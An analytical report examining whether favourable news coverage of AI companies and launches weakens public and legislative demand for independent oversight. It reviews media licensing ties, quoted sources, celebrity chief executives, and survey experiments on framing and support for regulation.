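Some cases favour the publishers. Vox exposed OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements in May 2024, less than two weeks before its parent company announced a licence with OpenAI, so the negotiations evidently did not stop the story. The Atlantic published an essay calling its own new deal a devil's bargain. Axios ran Fried's report on Astra's monitoring problems well after OpenAI had begun paying for its local newsrooms. However, such examples can't settle the matter, because we can't count any stories that editors quietly dropped.

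Better evidence comes from the car industry. The economists Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante, Brian Knight and Ananya Sen found that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly. So commercial ties can reduce reporting on safety, even where readers' lives are at stake. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because an advertiser can leave next month, whereas a licence commits an AI company to pay for years. That should make editors more willing to criticise the company until renewal approaches. Some publishers also have a financial reason to be hostile to AI companies. The New York Times has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2023, although it licensed its work to Amazon in 2025.

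A proper test would look at each publisher's AI coverage before and after it signed a licence, and compare it with coverage by similar publishers that did not sign. It would need to examine which stories the publishers ran as well as their tone.

Grants to newsrooms raise a similar problem. Technology companies mostly pay newsrooms to use AI. For example, OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project in 2023 to help local outlets experiment with it. Funders who worry about AI are more likely to pay for reporting on it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places fellows in newsrooms, has taken money from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a large funder of research on catastrophic risks from AI. Tarbell says its donors have no editorial control.

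That answer deals with interference in particular stories, but a funder can also influence coverage by choosing which kind of reporter to fund. Nielsen cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who complains that some journalism emphasizes possible human extinction and diverts attention from existing problems. If grants pushed reporters that way, they might raise demand for oversight of frontier models while leaving other harms unreported.

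Grants can also pay for the slow work that Porto says newsrooms can't afford. In Hendrix (2026), *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, the South African journalist Marché Arends describes her year-long investigation into companies that recruit African workers to train language models. She did it on a fellowship from the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds journalism. As with licences, there is little good evidence on whether either kind of grant changes coverage overall.

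Companies can also reward reporters without paying them, by choosing who gets into briefings. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that journalists must help spread the industry's narratives or face exclusion. Fried's article is hard to reconcile with a claim that strong. It is more plausible that reporters keep their access as long as they quote the company prominently and publish on time, which most would do anyway.

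### What a study of corporate influence found in the news

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms of capture" through which AI companies influence the rules that govern them. Some are familiar, such as lobbying and hiring former officials. Others involve persuasion, such as hyping a technology without evidence or playing down its risks. A separate group covers breaking existing laws or interpreting them in self-serving ways.

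The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that team members had gathered. The other 75 were Reuters articles, drawn from 24,629 search results and published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people coded each article. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms in total, and none in 11 articles. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent.

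Before the coders conferred, they had labelled exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they had no mechanism in common. They settled the differences by discussion, which is a recognised method, but another team could easily have reached a different total. That total, 249, also depends on the broad definition of capture, which includes breaches of copyright and privacy law.

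The University of Edinburgh's press summary, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, describes all 100 articles as published around those events, but the team selected only the Reuters articles that way. The summary does keep the most important caveat, that the researchers can't draw a causal link between attempts at influence and what happens to citizens.

Critics sometimes use this study to make claims it doesn't support well. It is evidence that companies try to shape regulation and that politicians repeat their arguments. But the researchers learned this by reading Reuters, so in these cases a mainstream news agency had reported the influence rather than concealed it. The articles were about regulation, which launch stories rarely are, so a reader who follows only launches would have missed most of what Birhane and colleagues counted.

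### Who is quoted, and who is trusted

Company voices dominate AI news in general, not only launch coverage. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles in which corporate figures were by far the most quoted, and no one from civil society was among the top 25. They also cite a study of the New York Times in which representatives of technology companies supplied 67 percent of quotations and civil society 6 percent. The newspaper tended to present the insiders as "experts" and the outsiders as "sceptics". Nielsen summarises Canadian research that also found few critical voices in established media and noted that outlets treat AI more as business news than as science.

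The most recent figures come from Sanchis, whose summary of coverage in the first half of 2026 says that chief executives made up almost half of all commentators. Her more detailed breakdown has a lower number:

| Commentators on AI | Share, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chief executives | 30% |
| Other senior executives | 25% |
| Regulators | 22% |
| Academics | 14% |
| NGOs and think tanks | 3% |
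| Creators | 3% |
| Journalists | 2% |
| Unions | 1% |

The breakdown is safer to rely on, and executives of all kinds still make up more than half of it. Very few people account for much of this. Among the ten most prominent AI chief executives, Elon Musk received 30 percent of the coverage, Sam Altman of OpenAI 28 percent and Dario Amodei of Anthropic 17 percent.

Sanchis also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries about whom they trust when they form opinions on AI. Academics were trusted most, and chief executives were among the least trusted. Nearly half trusted journalists. Coverage that quoted chief executives was the most positive, while journalists' own commentary was the most critical.

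If readers discount what executives tell them, a story full of executives may not reassure anybody, which complicates a simple version of the critics' claim. But a reader who disbelieves Brockman about Astra's safety still doesn't know what an independent tester would have found, and may not know that such testers exist. Executives also decide what gets discussed, and people can argue about whether AGI has arrived without trusting the executive who raised the question.

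### The celebrity chief executive

An older reason reporters put the boss in the story is that readers like people more than organisations. In *Believing one's own press* (2004), Hayward, Rindova and Pollock theorise that when a company keeps doing something distinctive, journalists credit its success to the chief executive's character and give too little weight to circumstances. The executive becomes a celebrity and then comes to believe the coverage. In the university's account of the paper (CU Boulder, 2004), Hayward says such executives "believe the hype and see themselves as invincible", which he thought had contributed a great deal to the corporate excesses of the preceding years.

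The paper is a theoretical account of how celebrity affects executives and their firms, and it makes no prediction about regulators. Applying it to AI oversight requires a further inference, that readers who credit a founder with a product may also judge its safety by the founder's character instead of asking who inspects the laboratory.

Explaining a company through one person works especially badly for AI companies. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips and used earlier models to help supervise the training, and hundreds of people must have made decisions that affected how Astra behaves.

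A later theory fits AI founders better in one respect. *The Shackles of CEO Celebrity* proposes that executives become famous by being cast as a creator, transformer, rebel or saviour, and that this role then limits how they can behave. Celebrity can also harm executives, because reporters who credit one person for growth will blame the same person for redundancies. Sanchis found that 11 percent of coverage of chief executives and AI in early 2026 concerned layoffs, and that 52 percent of those articles were negative.

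### Altman before the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go quite wrong. He proposed an agency that would license the most capable models, set safety standards and require independent audits. He also said that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released so far "vastly outweigh the risks", a line De and colleagues quote. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading for regulation. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new agency, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

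Two other witnesses testified alongside Altman. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted AI systems to undergo a safety review before wide release, as new medicines do. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Reporters could have covered the hearing as a disagreement among three experts about how to regulate AI. Instead, the New York Times headline was about Altman urging regulation, and much of the other coverage also focused on his appeal.

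Hayward and colleagues' theory explains this well. Other people supported licensing AI, including the man sitting next to Altman, but the idea became news as a surprising act by a famous founder. However, the coverage had the opposite effect on demand for oversight from the one the critics predict, because admiring stories about Altman put independent audits on front pages.

An idea that depends on a celebrity's support is vulnerable because he can change his mind. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. The arguments for an outside check had not obviously weakened in those two years, and the models had become far more capable. Coverage that had presented licensing as Altman's proposal gave readers little basis for judging it once he no longer supported it.

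### A magazine's person of the year

Time magazine made "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year for 2025. One of its covers reworked a famous 1932 photograph of construction workers eating lunch on a steel beam high above Manhattan, replacing them with eight people who ran technology companies, including Musk, Altman, Amodei and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The cover is close to a literal illustration of the theory, since it puts a few named bosses in the place of workers, most of whom have never been reliably identified.

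Time has always said that it gives the award for influence, for good or ill, and its citation credited the eight with both "wowing and worrying humanity". But the citation attributed even the worry to executives. None of the eight worked for a regulator or a testing institute, and a reader could conclude that these eight people will decide what happens next.

Time also has financial ties to the industry. Its owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, which sells AI products and has invested in Anthropic, and the magazine licenses its archive to OpenAI. Time discloses such ties in its reporting. But most other publications were covering the same people just as intensely, so the ties aren't needed to explain the choice.

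### Theranos

Critics of founder worship often bring up Theranos, a Silicon Valley company that claimed to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, had left Stanford at 19. In June 2014 Fortune put her on its cover, with an article in which Roger Parloff wrote that Theranos offered some 200 tests without a syringe. This was false, and Parloff later published an account of how the company had misled him. By then, investors had valued Theranos at about $9 billion.

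The New Yorker's December 2014 profile was more careful. Ken Auletta called Holmes's explanation of her technology "comically vague" and reported outsiders' doubts about the lack of published data, though the article still reads mainly as the story of a remarkable young woman. It contained enough detail to make a pathologist who read it, Adam Clapper, suspicious. He contacted John Carreyrou, an investigative reporter at the Wall Street Journal, and helped start the investigation that brought the company down.

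Carreyrou's first article appeared in October 2015. It reported, citing former employees, that Theranos ran only a small fraction of its tests on its own device and did most of them on conventional machines. Regulators had already acted by then, although the usual account is that they responded to the article. The Food and Drug Administration inspected the company in August and September. Federal laboratory inspectors also arrived in September, shortly after a former employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to their agency. Cheung was also one of Carreyrou's sources, so his reporting and the official inquiry were connected well before the article was published.

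In January 2016 the laboratory regulator found that practices at the company's California laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. In July it banned Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. The Securities and Exchange Commission charged her with fraud in March 2018, and a jury convicted her of defrauding investors in January 2022.

The flattering profiles probably did delay scrutiny, by helping Theranos attract investors and patients whose confidence then impressed other people. AI companies compare well with Theranos in one respect, because Theranos hid its machines, while millions of people can try a new model and notice if it doesn't work. A second difference should worry anyone who relies on the press to find problems. Cheung could write to an agency with the legal power to inspect a laboratory and shut it down, but when OpenAI released Astra, the American review before launch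 was voluntary.

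## Does favourable coverage make the public want less regulation?

In experiments so far, people who read a favourable article about AI wanted about as much regulation as people who read nothing, or slightly less. The gap is wider between readers of favourable and critical articles, and the critics' claim depends on that comparison. But the effects are small compared with the existing demand for regulation.

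### How much regulation people already want

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* describes a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. Sixty-five percent of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8 percent said it had done too much. The share who said "too little" was 83 percent among those who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country over the next ten years, 57 percent among those who expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 43 percent among those who expected a very positive impact.

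People who are hopeful about AI are therefore less keen on regulating it, as the critics would predict. But most of the very hopeful people who didn't want more regulation thought the current amount was about right, and hardly any thought there was too much. Only about 90 people, or about 7 percent of the sample, were very hopeful, so the 43 percent could easily be off by ten points.

As a rough calculation, suppose admiring coverage persuaded one American in ten to expect a very positive impact instead of equal good and harm, and that these people also adopted the typical views of very hopeful people on regulation. The share of the public saying "too little" would fall by a tenth of the 14-point gap, or 1.4 points. If coverage turned one American in ten from very negative to very positive, the share would fall by 4 points. Persuading that many people would be remarkable in either case, and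 around 60 percent of the public would still want more regulation.

Polls from later in 2026 found similar levels of demand for regulation, whoever paid for them. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, reports in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66 percent wanted more regulation in October, as did 57 percent of people who said they love the technology. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 80 percent of registered voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults thought so in September.

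Navigator's figure was 60 percent in December 2025, after a year in which CARMA classed most AI coverage worldwide as positive. So mostly favourable coverage had not left Americans content with the existing rules, though a poll can't rule out that it kept the figure lower than it would otherwise have been. The figure rose to 66 percent during a year when coverage became more negative, but this doesn't show that the coverage caused the rise, since people were also hearing about AI at work and from friends.

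Independent oversight is only one form of regulation, and people can want strict rules while still expecting AI companies to do much of the regulating. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts from outside both government and the industry, 33 percent chose a new federal agency, and 21 percent chose AI companies. A Harris poll described in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) found that 74 percent of voters favoured regulation by a bipartisan government agency. However, 54 percent of the Fox respondents gave the tech industry a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, slightly more than the 51 percent who gave the federal government that much.

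Framing AI development as a race with China seems to weaken this demand less than one might expect. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China, but more of them want the government to restrict AI development than to promote it. Few want to stop AI altogether. When Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* forced voters to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. However, that question stated the trade-off and mentioned safety, whereas a news story about the race may never mention safety.

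All these answers also take little effort to give. In an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) recorded both what respondents said they wanted and whether they signed online petitions. Signing a petition takes little effort too, but it does require people to act.

### An article on AI's benefits, and one on its risks

Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen ran the most direct test of whether an article's tone changes support for regulation, published in *Science Communication* in 2025 as *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States*. In May 2024 they surveyed 3,165 Americans from an online panel that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race.

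All respondents read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group then went straight to the questions. A second group first read a 426-word mock news article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", about more accurate diagnosis, more efficient work, safer streets through facial recognition and lessons tailored to each pupil. The rest read a 405-word article that presented the same topics as dangers, warning, for example, that students might no longer learn to write.

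The table shows how far each article moved the average answer away from the control group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Question | Favourable article | Unfavourable article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
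| How important is it for the federal government to regulate AI? | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

An increase of 0.21 would result if 21 in every 100 readers moved up one point and the others stayed where they were. The researchers had predicted that the favourable article would reduce support for regulation, but they found no sign that it did. Its readers thought better of AI and were happier for companies to develop it, but they considered federal regulation about as important as the control group did.

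"No significant change" is a weaker finding than "no effect". The p-value for the unfavourable article's effect on support for regulation was 0.008, which implies a margin of error of about 0.16 points either way. The favourable group was nearly the same size, so its margin of error was probably similar. If the favourable article had lowered support by 0.1 points, the experiment would probably not have detected the change.

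The groups were also uneven, with 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read the favourable article and 877 who read the unfavourable one. One likely reason is that the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which could not apply to the control group because they had no article to read. If so, the experiment compares patient readers with a control group that includes impatient people. Nobody knows whether patient people respond differently to news about AI, but the mismatch makes the comparison less reliable than the experiment's size suggests.

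The favourable article also differed from launch coverage. It described what AI might do for ordinary people, and the researchers' account of it mentions no product launch or founder. The question about federal regulation was general, so we can't tell how either article affected support for outside testing of frontier models.

### The same test with environmental claims

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) got a result closer to what the critics expect, though on a narrower subject. They recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Some read a paragraph saying that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would consume as much electricity a year as Ireland. In each group, half saw the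 claim credited to a scientist and half saw it credited to a news article. A control group read nothing.

Respondents then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies on a scale from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 41.65. The two favourable versions together lowered support by 4.2 points (one-sided p = 0.069), and the one credited to the news lowered it by 6.0 points (one-sided p = 0.034). The unfavourable versions raised support by 5.4 points (one-sided p = 0.027).

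A one-sided p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large in the predicted direction if the message has no effect. The test is legitimate here because the researchers registered their predictions beforehand. The more common two-sided test also counts changes in the opposite direction, which roughly doubles the p-values, to 0.138 for the favourable messages together and 0.069 for the news version. Both are then above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The paper's abstract still lists lower support for regulation among the effects of favourable messages, without this caveat.

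The next table adds each estimated effect to the control group's average. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals for the change.

| What people read | Support for stricter regulation | Change from control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.7 | |
| Favourable, credited to a scientist | 39.2 | −2.5 (−8.9 to 3.9) |
| Favourable, credited to the news | 35.7 | −6.0 (−12.4 to 0.5) |
| Unfavourable, credited to a scientist | 49.3 | +7.6 (1.3 to 13.9) |
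| Unfavourable, credited to the news | 44.9 | +3.3 (−3.1 to 9.7) |

Zero is the neutral point, so people who read the favourable news version still clearly supported stricter regulation on average. Even at the bottom of the range, support would be about 29. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the favourable news version lowers average support from about 71 to 68. These averages don't measure how many people switched from support to opposition, but with a shift this small, it is unlikely that large numbers did.

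The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, whether people preferred a fridge with AI in it, and the unfavourable message moved people more when it came from a scientist. These results do not show that favourable news is especially persuasive because it comes from journalists. With four versions to choose from, it is usually possible to find a result that supports a given argument.

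Two details favour the critics, however. When the researchers applied their registered rule for excluding inattentive people, the drop in support after the favourable news version became significant at the 5 percent level. They had loosened that rule because it removed more people from some groups than from others. The favourable paragraph also said that AI would save far more energy if combined with efficiency policies, which may have kept some readers sympathetic to government action. A purely admiring text might have reduced support further.

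The favourable messages had a much larger effect on support for subsidies. Support for government funding of AI-enabled heating and cooling rose by 15.4 points, from 6.7 to about 22. Palm and her colleagues' favourable article also raised support for developing AI, but did not detectably change support for regulation. In both experiments, favourable messages about AI increased support for promoting the technology more than they reduced support for restricting it. This could still affect oversight, because a government with little time may grant subsidies first and delay regulation.

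### Compared with what?

Both experiments compare each message with no message, but the critics are comparing admiring coverage with sceptical coverage. The relevant figure is therefore the difference between the favourable and unfavourable groups.

In both experiments, readers of the favourable text wanted less regulation than readers of the critical one. The gap was 9.7 points in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, and chance is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.001). In Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen's, it was about 0.2 points if the favourable article did not change support for regulation, and a little more if it lowered support slightly. More than half of the gap in each case came from the critical text raising support, so an admiring launch story may reduce demand for regulation mainly by taking the space where a critical one could have run.

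These gaps are probably larger than a change of tone at a real newspaper would produce, because the unfavourable texts were almost entirely negative. A careful reporter who adds an independent tester's view to a launch story will usually still mention the product's benefits.

In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*) showed 1,936 American adults a sentence about AI improving lives, a sentence about it bringing dangers and perhaps the end of humanity, both sentences, or neither. Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.59 among people who saw the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who saw the frightening one, 2.55 among those who saw both, and 2.50 among those who saw neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant, and it was small.

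This test was weaker because it used a single sentence instead of a news article, and asked about developing AI, funding research and banning AI altogether, but not about regulation. The results suggest that mixed messages leave support roughly unchanged, although the differences were too small to establish this. Pictures of virtual assistants or film villains had no effect alone, but when they matched the text they widened the gap in support between the hopeful and frightening sentences. Support ranged from 2.70 with the hopeful sentence and images of Alexa and Siri to 2.22 with the frightening sentence and images of murderous film machines. Real launch coverage pairs hopeful words with attractive product photographs, so tests that use text alone may miss part of its effect.

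Launch coverage also combines favourable content with a particular kind of source, usually an executive. The experiment in Mitts and Raviv's *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (2024) can separate the effects of the two. They randomly varied what a message said and who delivered it, then measured support for policies regulating AI. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, automation at work, and the social effects of large language models. The same design could test whether an executive's praise for a new product reassures readers more or less than the same praise from an academic. Sanchis's finding that people trust chief executives much less than academics suggests that the executive's praise would reassure them less.

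### Does bad news count for more?

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen found that the unfavourable article changed support for regulation but the favourable one did not. If this pattern is real, critical coverage can somewhat increase public demand for oversight, but favourable coverage can do little to reduce it.

The evidence that this asymmetry is specific to regulation is weak, though. Their unfavourable article had a larger effect on every question, moving support for AI development by 0.67 points, compared with 0.24 for the favourable one. Its effect on support for regulation was a bit under a third of its effect on support for development. If the favourable article worked in the same proportion, it would have lowered support for regulation by less than 0.08 points, too little for the experiment to detect. The unfavourable article may simply have been more striking. In Brodeur and colleagues'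 experiment, the effects on support for regulation were nearly symmetrical, at 4.2 points down and 5.4 points up.

There is still a good reason to expect favourable coverage to affect support for regulation somewhat less than coverage of dangers does. An article about a danger gives readers a direct argument for regulation, but readers can value a benefit they have read about and still want the technology inspected. A favourable article would probably turn them against regulation only if it added that rules would delay the benefits or hand them to a rival. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen's article was about the benefits themselves. Some launch coverage adds the argument about delay, usually by quoting an executive, so these experiments provide little evidence about the effects of such coverage.

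Support for regulation was already high, so an unfavourable article had less room to raise it than a favourable one had to lower it. Limited room on the scale therefore can't explain the lopsided result, because it should have made the favourable article's effect larger.

Alarming news does not always increase public demand for regulation either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that prominent warnings about human extinction increased public interest in regulation.

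### One article and years of coverage

The critics' claim is about years of coverage, but each of these experiments used only one article or paragraph. Repetition could make the effect of actual news coverage larger. A reader who sees fifty launch stories may gradually come to regard AI as a series of useful products, even if no single story changes her mind. Bingaman and colleagues wrote that their results may have been modest because participants saw brief messages only once, and they suggested testing repeated exposure.

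Past coverage also complicates the comparison with a control group. Palm and her colleagues note that, in earlier surveys, most Americans said they had heard at least a little about AI, though many of its applications were unfamiliar to them. If much of what they had heard was favourable, a mock article about AI's benefits may have added little to their existing impression. An experiment would then find almost no effect of favourable coverage even if its accumulated effect was large. An unfavourable article would be newer to readers and would change their views more, as it did in Palm and her colleagues' experiment.

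The most serious problem is that the survey questions mention regulation. Entman argued that news framing can keep a remedy from occurring to people by leaving it out. Asking how important it is for the government to regulate AI reminds respondents that it could, which undoes the omission before the survey measures its effect. If celebratory coverage works mainly by keeping independent testing out of people's minds, these experiments could not have detected that effect. Researchers would have to ask an open question, such as what should happen before a company releases a powerful model, and count how many people mention outside testers unprompted.

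Surveys that ask people to rank issues come a little closer. Although 66 percent of Navigator's respondents wanted more regulation of AI, only 21 percent put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, against 61 percent for inflation and the cost of living. The 21 percent was up sharply from 7 percent in December 2025 and 11 percent in August 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in the middle of that rise, which fits the idea that heavy coverage raises concern whatever its tone, but so much else happened in AI that month that the timing proves little. Since most Americans already say AI needs more regulation but rank other issues higher, coverage has more room to influence how urgent the subject seems than whether people tell pollsters they support regulation.

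Other features of the experiments could also inflate the measured effect. Researchers question respondents minutes after they read an article, before they have had time to forget it. Respondents have to pay attention, while many people at home would see the headline and scroll on. Outside a survey, favourable articles also compete with unfavourable ones, other news and friends' complaints about chatbots. Some respondents may guess what the researcher is looking for and answer accordingly. Anand and colleagues found near-zero effects on policy preferences with a real news site, which also suggests that a strong reaction to a mock article may not carry over to ordinary reading.

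This evidence does not establish which set of errors is larger. In a better experiment, researchers would pay people to read a real outlet's launch coverage for several months, randomly choose whose feed includes outside experts, and ask all the participants for their views on oversight some weeks after they stopped reading.

### Trust in the companies

Some researchers have looked instead at lasting attitudes, which years of coverage could have shaped. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to examine how trust in AI companies related to support for slowing AI development and for banning certain advanced systems. The survey measured trust partly by asking whether the creators of large language models put safety before profit.

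People who trusted AI companies more were less willing to slow them down. With demographic factors and other kinds of trust held constant, each standard deviation of extra trust in the industry was associated with 0.27 standard deviations less support for a slowdown and 0.11 less for bans. When people's views of how risky AI is were also held constant, the figure for a slowdown shrank to 0.14 and the figure for bans disappeared. By contrast, people who trusted government more were more supportive of both policies.

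Celebratory coverage might produce this pattern by making companies look trustworthy, but so might other things. Someone who dislikes government interference may decide that the companies can be trusted because the alternative is regulation. Someone who uses a helpful chatbot every day may come to trust its maker without reading any news. The survey took place at one time, so it can't establish which attitude came first, and it did not record whether the news people saw was admiring or critical. Respondents who encountered AI and stories about it more often also trusted the industry more, but this measure combines using AI with hearing about it.

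The drop from 0.27 to 0.14 after the researchers added perceived risk is hard to interpret for the same reason. If trusting a company makes people see less risk, 0.14 is too low an estimate of trust's influence, because it leaves out the effect trust has through perceived risk. If people trust the companies because they see little risk in AI, 0.27 is too high.

Slowdowns and bans are also much stronger measures than independent oversight. A person who trusts OpenAI may oppose both but be happy for an outside auditor to confirm that the trust is deserved. Someone who distrusts everyone involved may want a ban because no auditor would satisfy them.

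Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"*, surveyed 981 American adults and found that trust predicted opinions of AI better than media use did. News could still affect opinion through trust, but how much news people consume is a poor guide to what they think. Coverage that relies on executives is also at a disadvantage, because Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports distrust of Big Tech in both parties.

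Following the same people over time gives better evidence. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 1,205 Americans in March 2020 and again about six months later. News coverage in that period presented AI as social progress more often than as a danger (55 to 33 percent). People who followed technology news almost every day became about 0.3 points more favourable to AI, on a five-point scale, than those who rarely did, after adjustment for their initial opinions.

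That is the best sign in this research that real, repeated, mostly favourable coverage makes people like AI more. The study can't rule out that people who follow technology news warmed to AI for other reasons, such as new gadgets at home. It also included no questions about regulation. The survey experiments suggest that liking AI more by this amount would reduce support for regulation only a little, if at all.

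News coverage could also influence whether people think AI rules are adequate. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements was strongly related to whether people thought the EU's planned AI rules were adequate. People who searched for information about AI were more likely to have heard of those rules, but being informed was much more weakly related to support for legal requirements. These are correlations too. If they are causal, a launch story could lower demand for regulation without praising anyone, by mentioning that the government reviewed the model but omitting that the review was voluntary.

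## Do legislators and regulators respond to news coverage?

In several studies, legislators and regulators respond to news coverage, but mostly by talking about a subject or making quick decisions that demand little of them. There is less evidence that coverage leads them to pass laws or open investigations. The studies measure the amount or subject of coverage, and none compares admiring with sceptical coverage of the same event. They can show whether coverage influences officials, but supporting the critics' claim about its tone still requires an inference.

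### What members of Congress tweeted about

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether members of Congress paid more attention to AI when the public or the press did. He collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence", all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to mark which texts mentioned AI's economic promise (innovation), its social and ethical effects (ethics), or rivalry between countries (competition). One text could count under all three.

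Schiff compared the weekly totals in two ways. The simpler method checked whether two groups' totals rose and fell in the same week. The other, vector autoregression, tests which group's changes came first. For example, it predicts this week's number of congressional tweets from all three groups' totals in the previous two weeks. If earlier public tweets improve the prediction beyond what Congress's own earlier tweets can do, public attention "leads" congressional attention. The model also tests every other direction, so it would show if Congress led the public.

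The table shows how much congressional tweets on a subject changed in the same week that public tweets or Times articles on it rose by one standard deviation, roughly a typical weekly swing.

| Subject | Rise in public tweets | Rise in Times articles |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22.4% (p = 0.003) | +13.1% (p = 0.024) |
| Innovation | +20.2% (p = 0.015) | +18.0% (p = 0.012) |
| Ethics | +13.1% (p = 0.149) | +13.6% (p = 0.079) |
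| Competition | +3.7% (p = 0.733) | +3.7% (p = 0.736) |

Vector autoregression gave similar results for the public. Public attention led congressional attention to AI in general and to innovation, but not to ethics or competition. Congressional attention did not lead public attention. The result for the newspaper was borderline because the range of plausible effects included zero.

The effects are also small in absolute terms. The 13.1 percent rise for the Times amounts to less than one extra tweet a week from the whole of Congress. Schiff calculates the percentages from a baseline of 6.66 tweets a week, but 1,477 tweets over three years average about 9.5 a week. Against that average, the rise would be about 9 percent.

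The Times may not have been influencing Congress at all. In weeks when members of Congress tweeted more about AI, the Times published 8.5 percent more articles about it, so reporters may have been following politicians, or both may have been reacting to the same events. Schiff's models do not include events such as product launches. If a company released a model on a Friday, enthusiasts might tweet about it that night and congressional offices the following week. The public would then appear to lead Congress even if neither had influenced the other.

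Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress only when it discusses AI in general or its economic side. The table doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The Times estimates for innovation (18.0 percent) and ethics (13.6 percent) differ mainly in that the first passes the usual test of statistical significance and the second just misses it. The keyword method also blurs the two subjects. It counted almost 90 percent of the Times articles as innovation and 68 percent as ethics, so it must have counted most as both.

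Congress became more interested in AI ethics during these years. The share of its AI tweets that discussed ethics grew from almost none to about half, while the share among public #AI tweets rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Something other than the public #AI discussion must have caused most of the change in Congress. News coverage is one possible cause, since the share of Times articles on AI that touched on ethics rose from around 70 to over 90 percent, but academics and campaigners were also pressing the issue.

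Schiff also expects people who tweet about #AI to be younger, more educated and more often male than the population. He cites research by Barberá and colleagues on 100 policy topics, which found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. Tweeting is one of the least demanding ways for a member of Congress to engage with an issue, and fewer than half of the 639 members whose accounts Schiff identified tweeted about AI.

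### State legislators and their inboxes

An experiment avoids the problem of shared causes because it assigns messages at random. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each email told a story, offered expert information or, as a control, only described the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also varied in whether they emphasised technological competition or ethics.

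Emails with expert information got 28 percent more engagement than the control emails, and emails with stories got 34 percent more. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had engaged, about 13 in 100 would have engaged in each of the other groups. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition, which also suggests that politicians don't ignore the ethical side of AI.

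In their account of the study, Schiff and Schiff count an office as engaged if someone clicked on the fact sheet or story, clicked to register for a webinar on AI, or attended it. A click shows only brief interest from somebody in the office, quite possibly an aide. Attending a webinar takes more commitment, but a legislator who wants to attract AI companies to the state has as much reason to attend as one who wants to regulate them. None of these measures records what legislators thought about regulation or how they voted.

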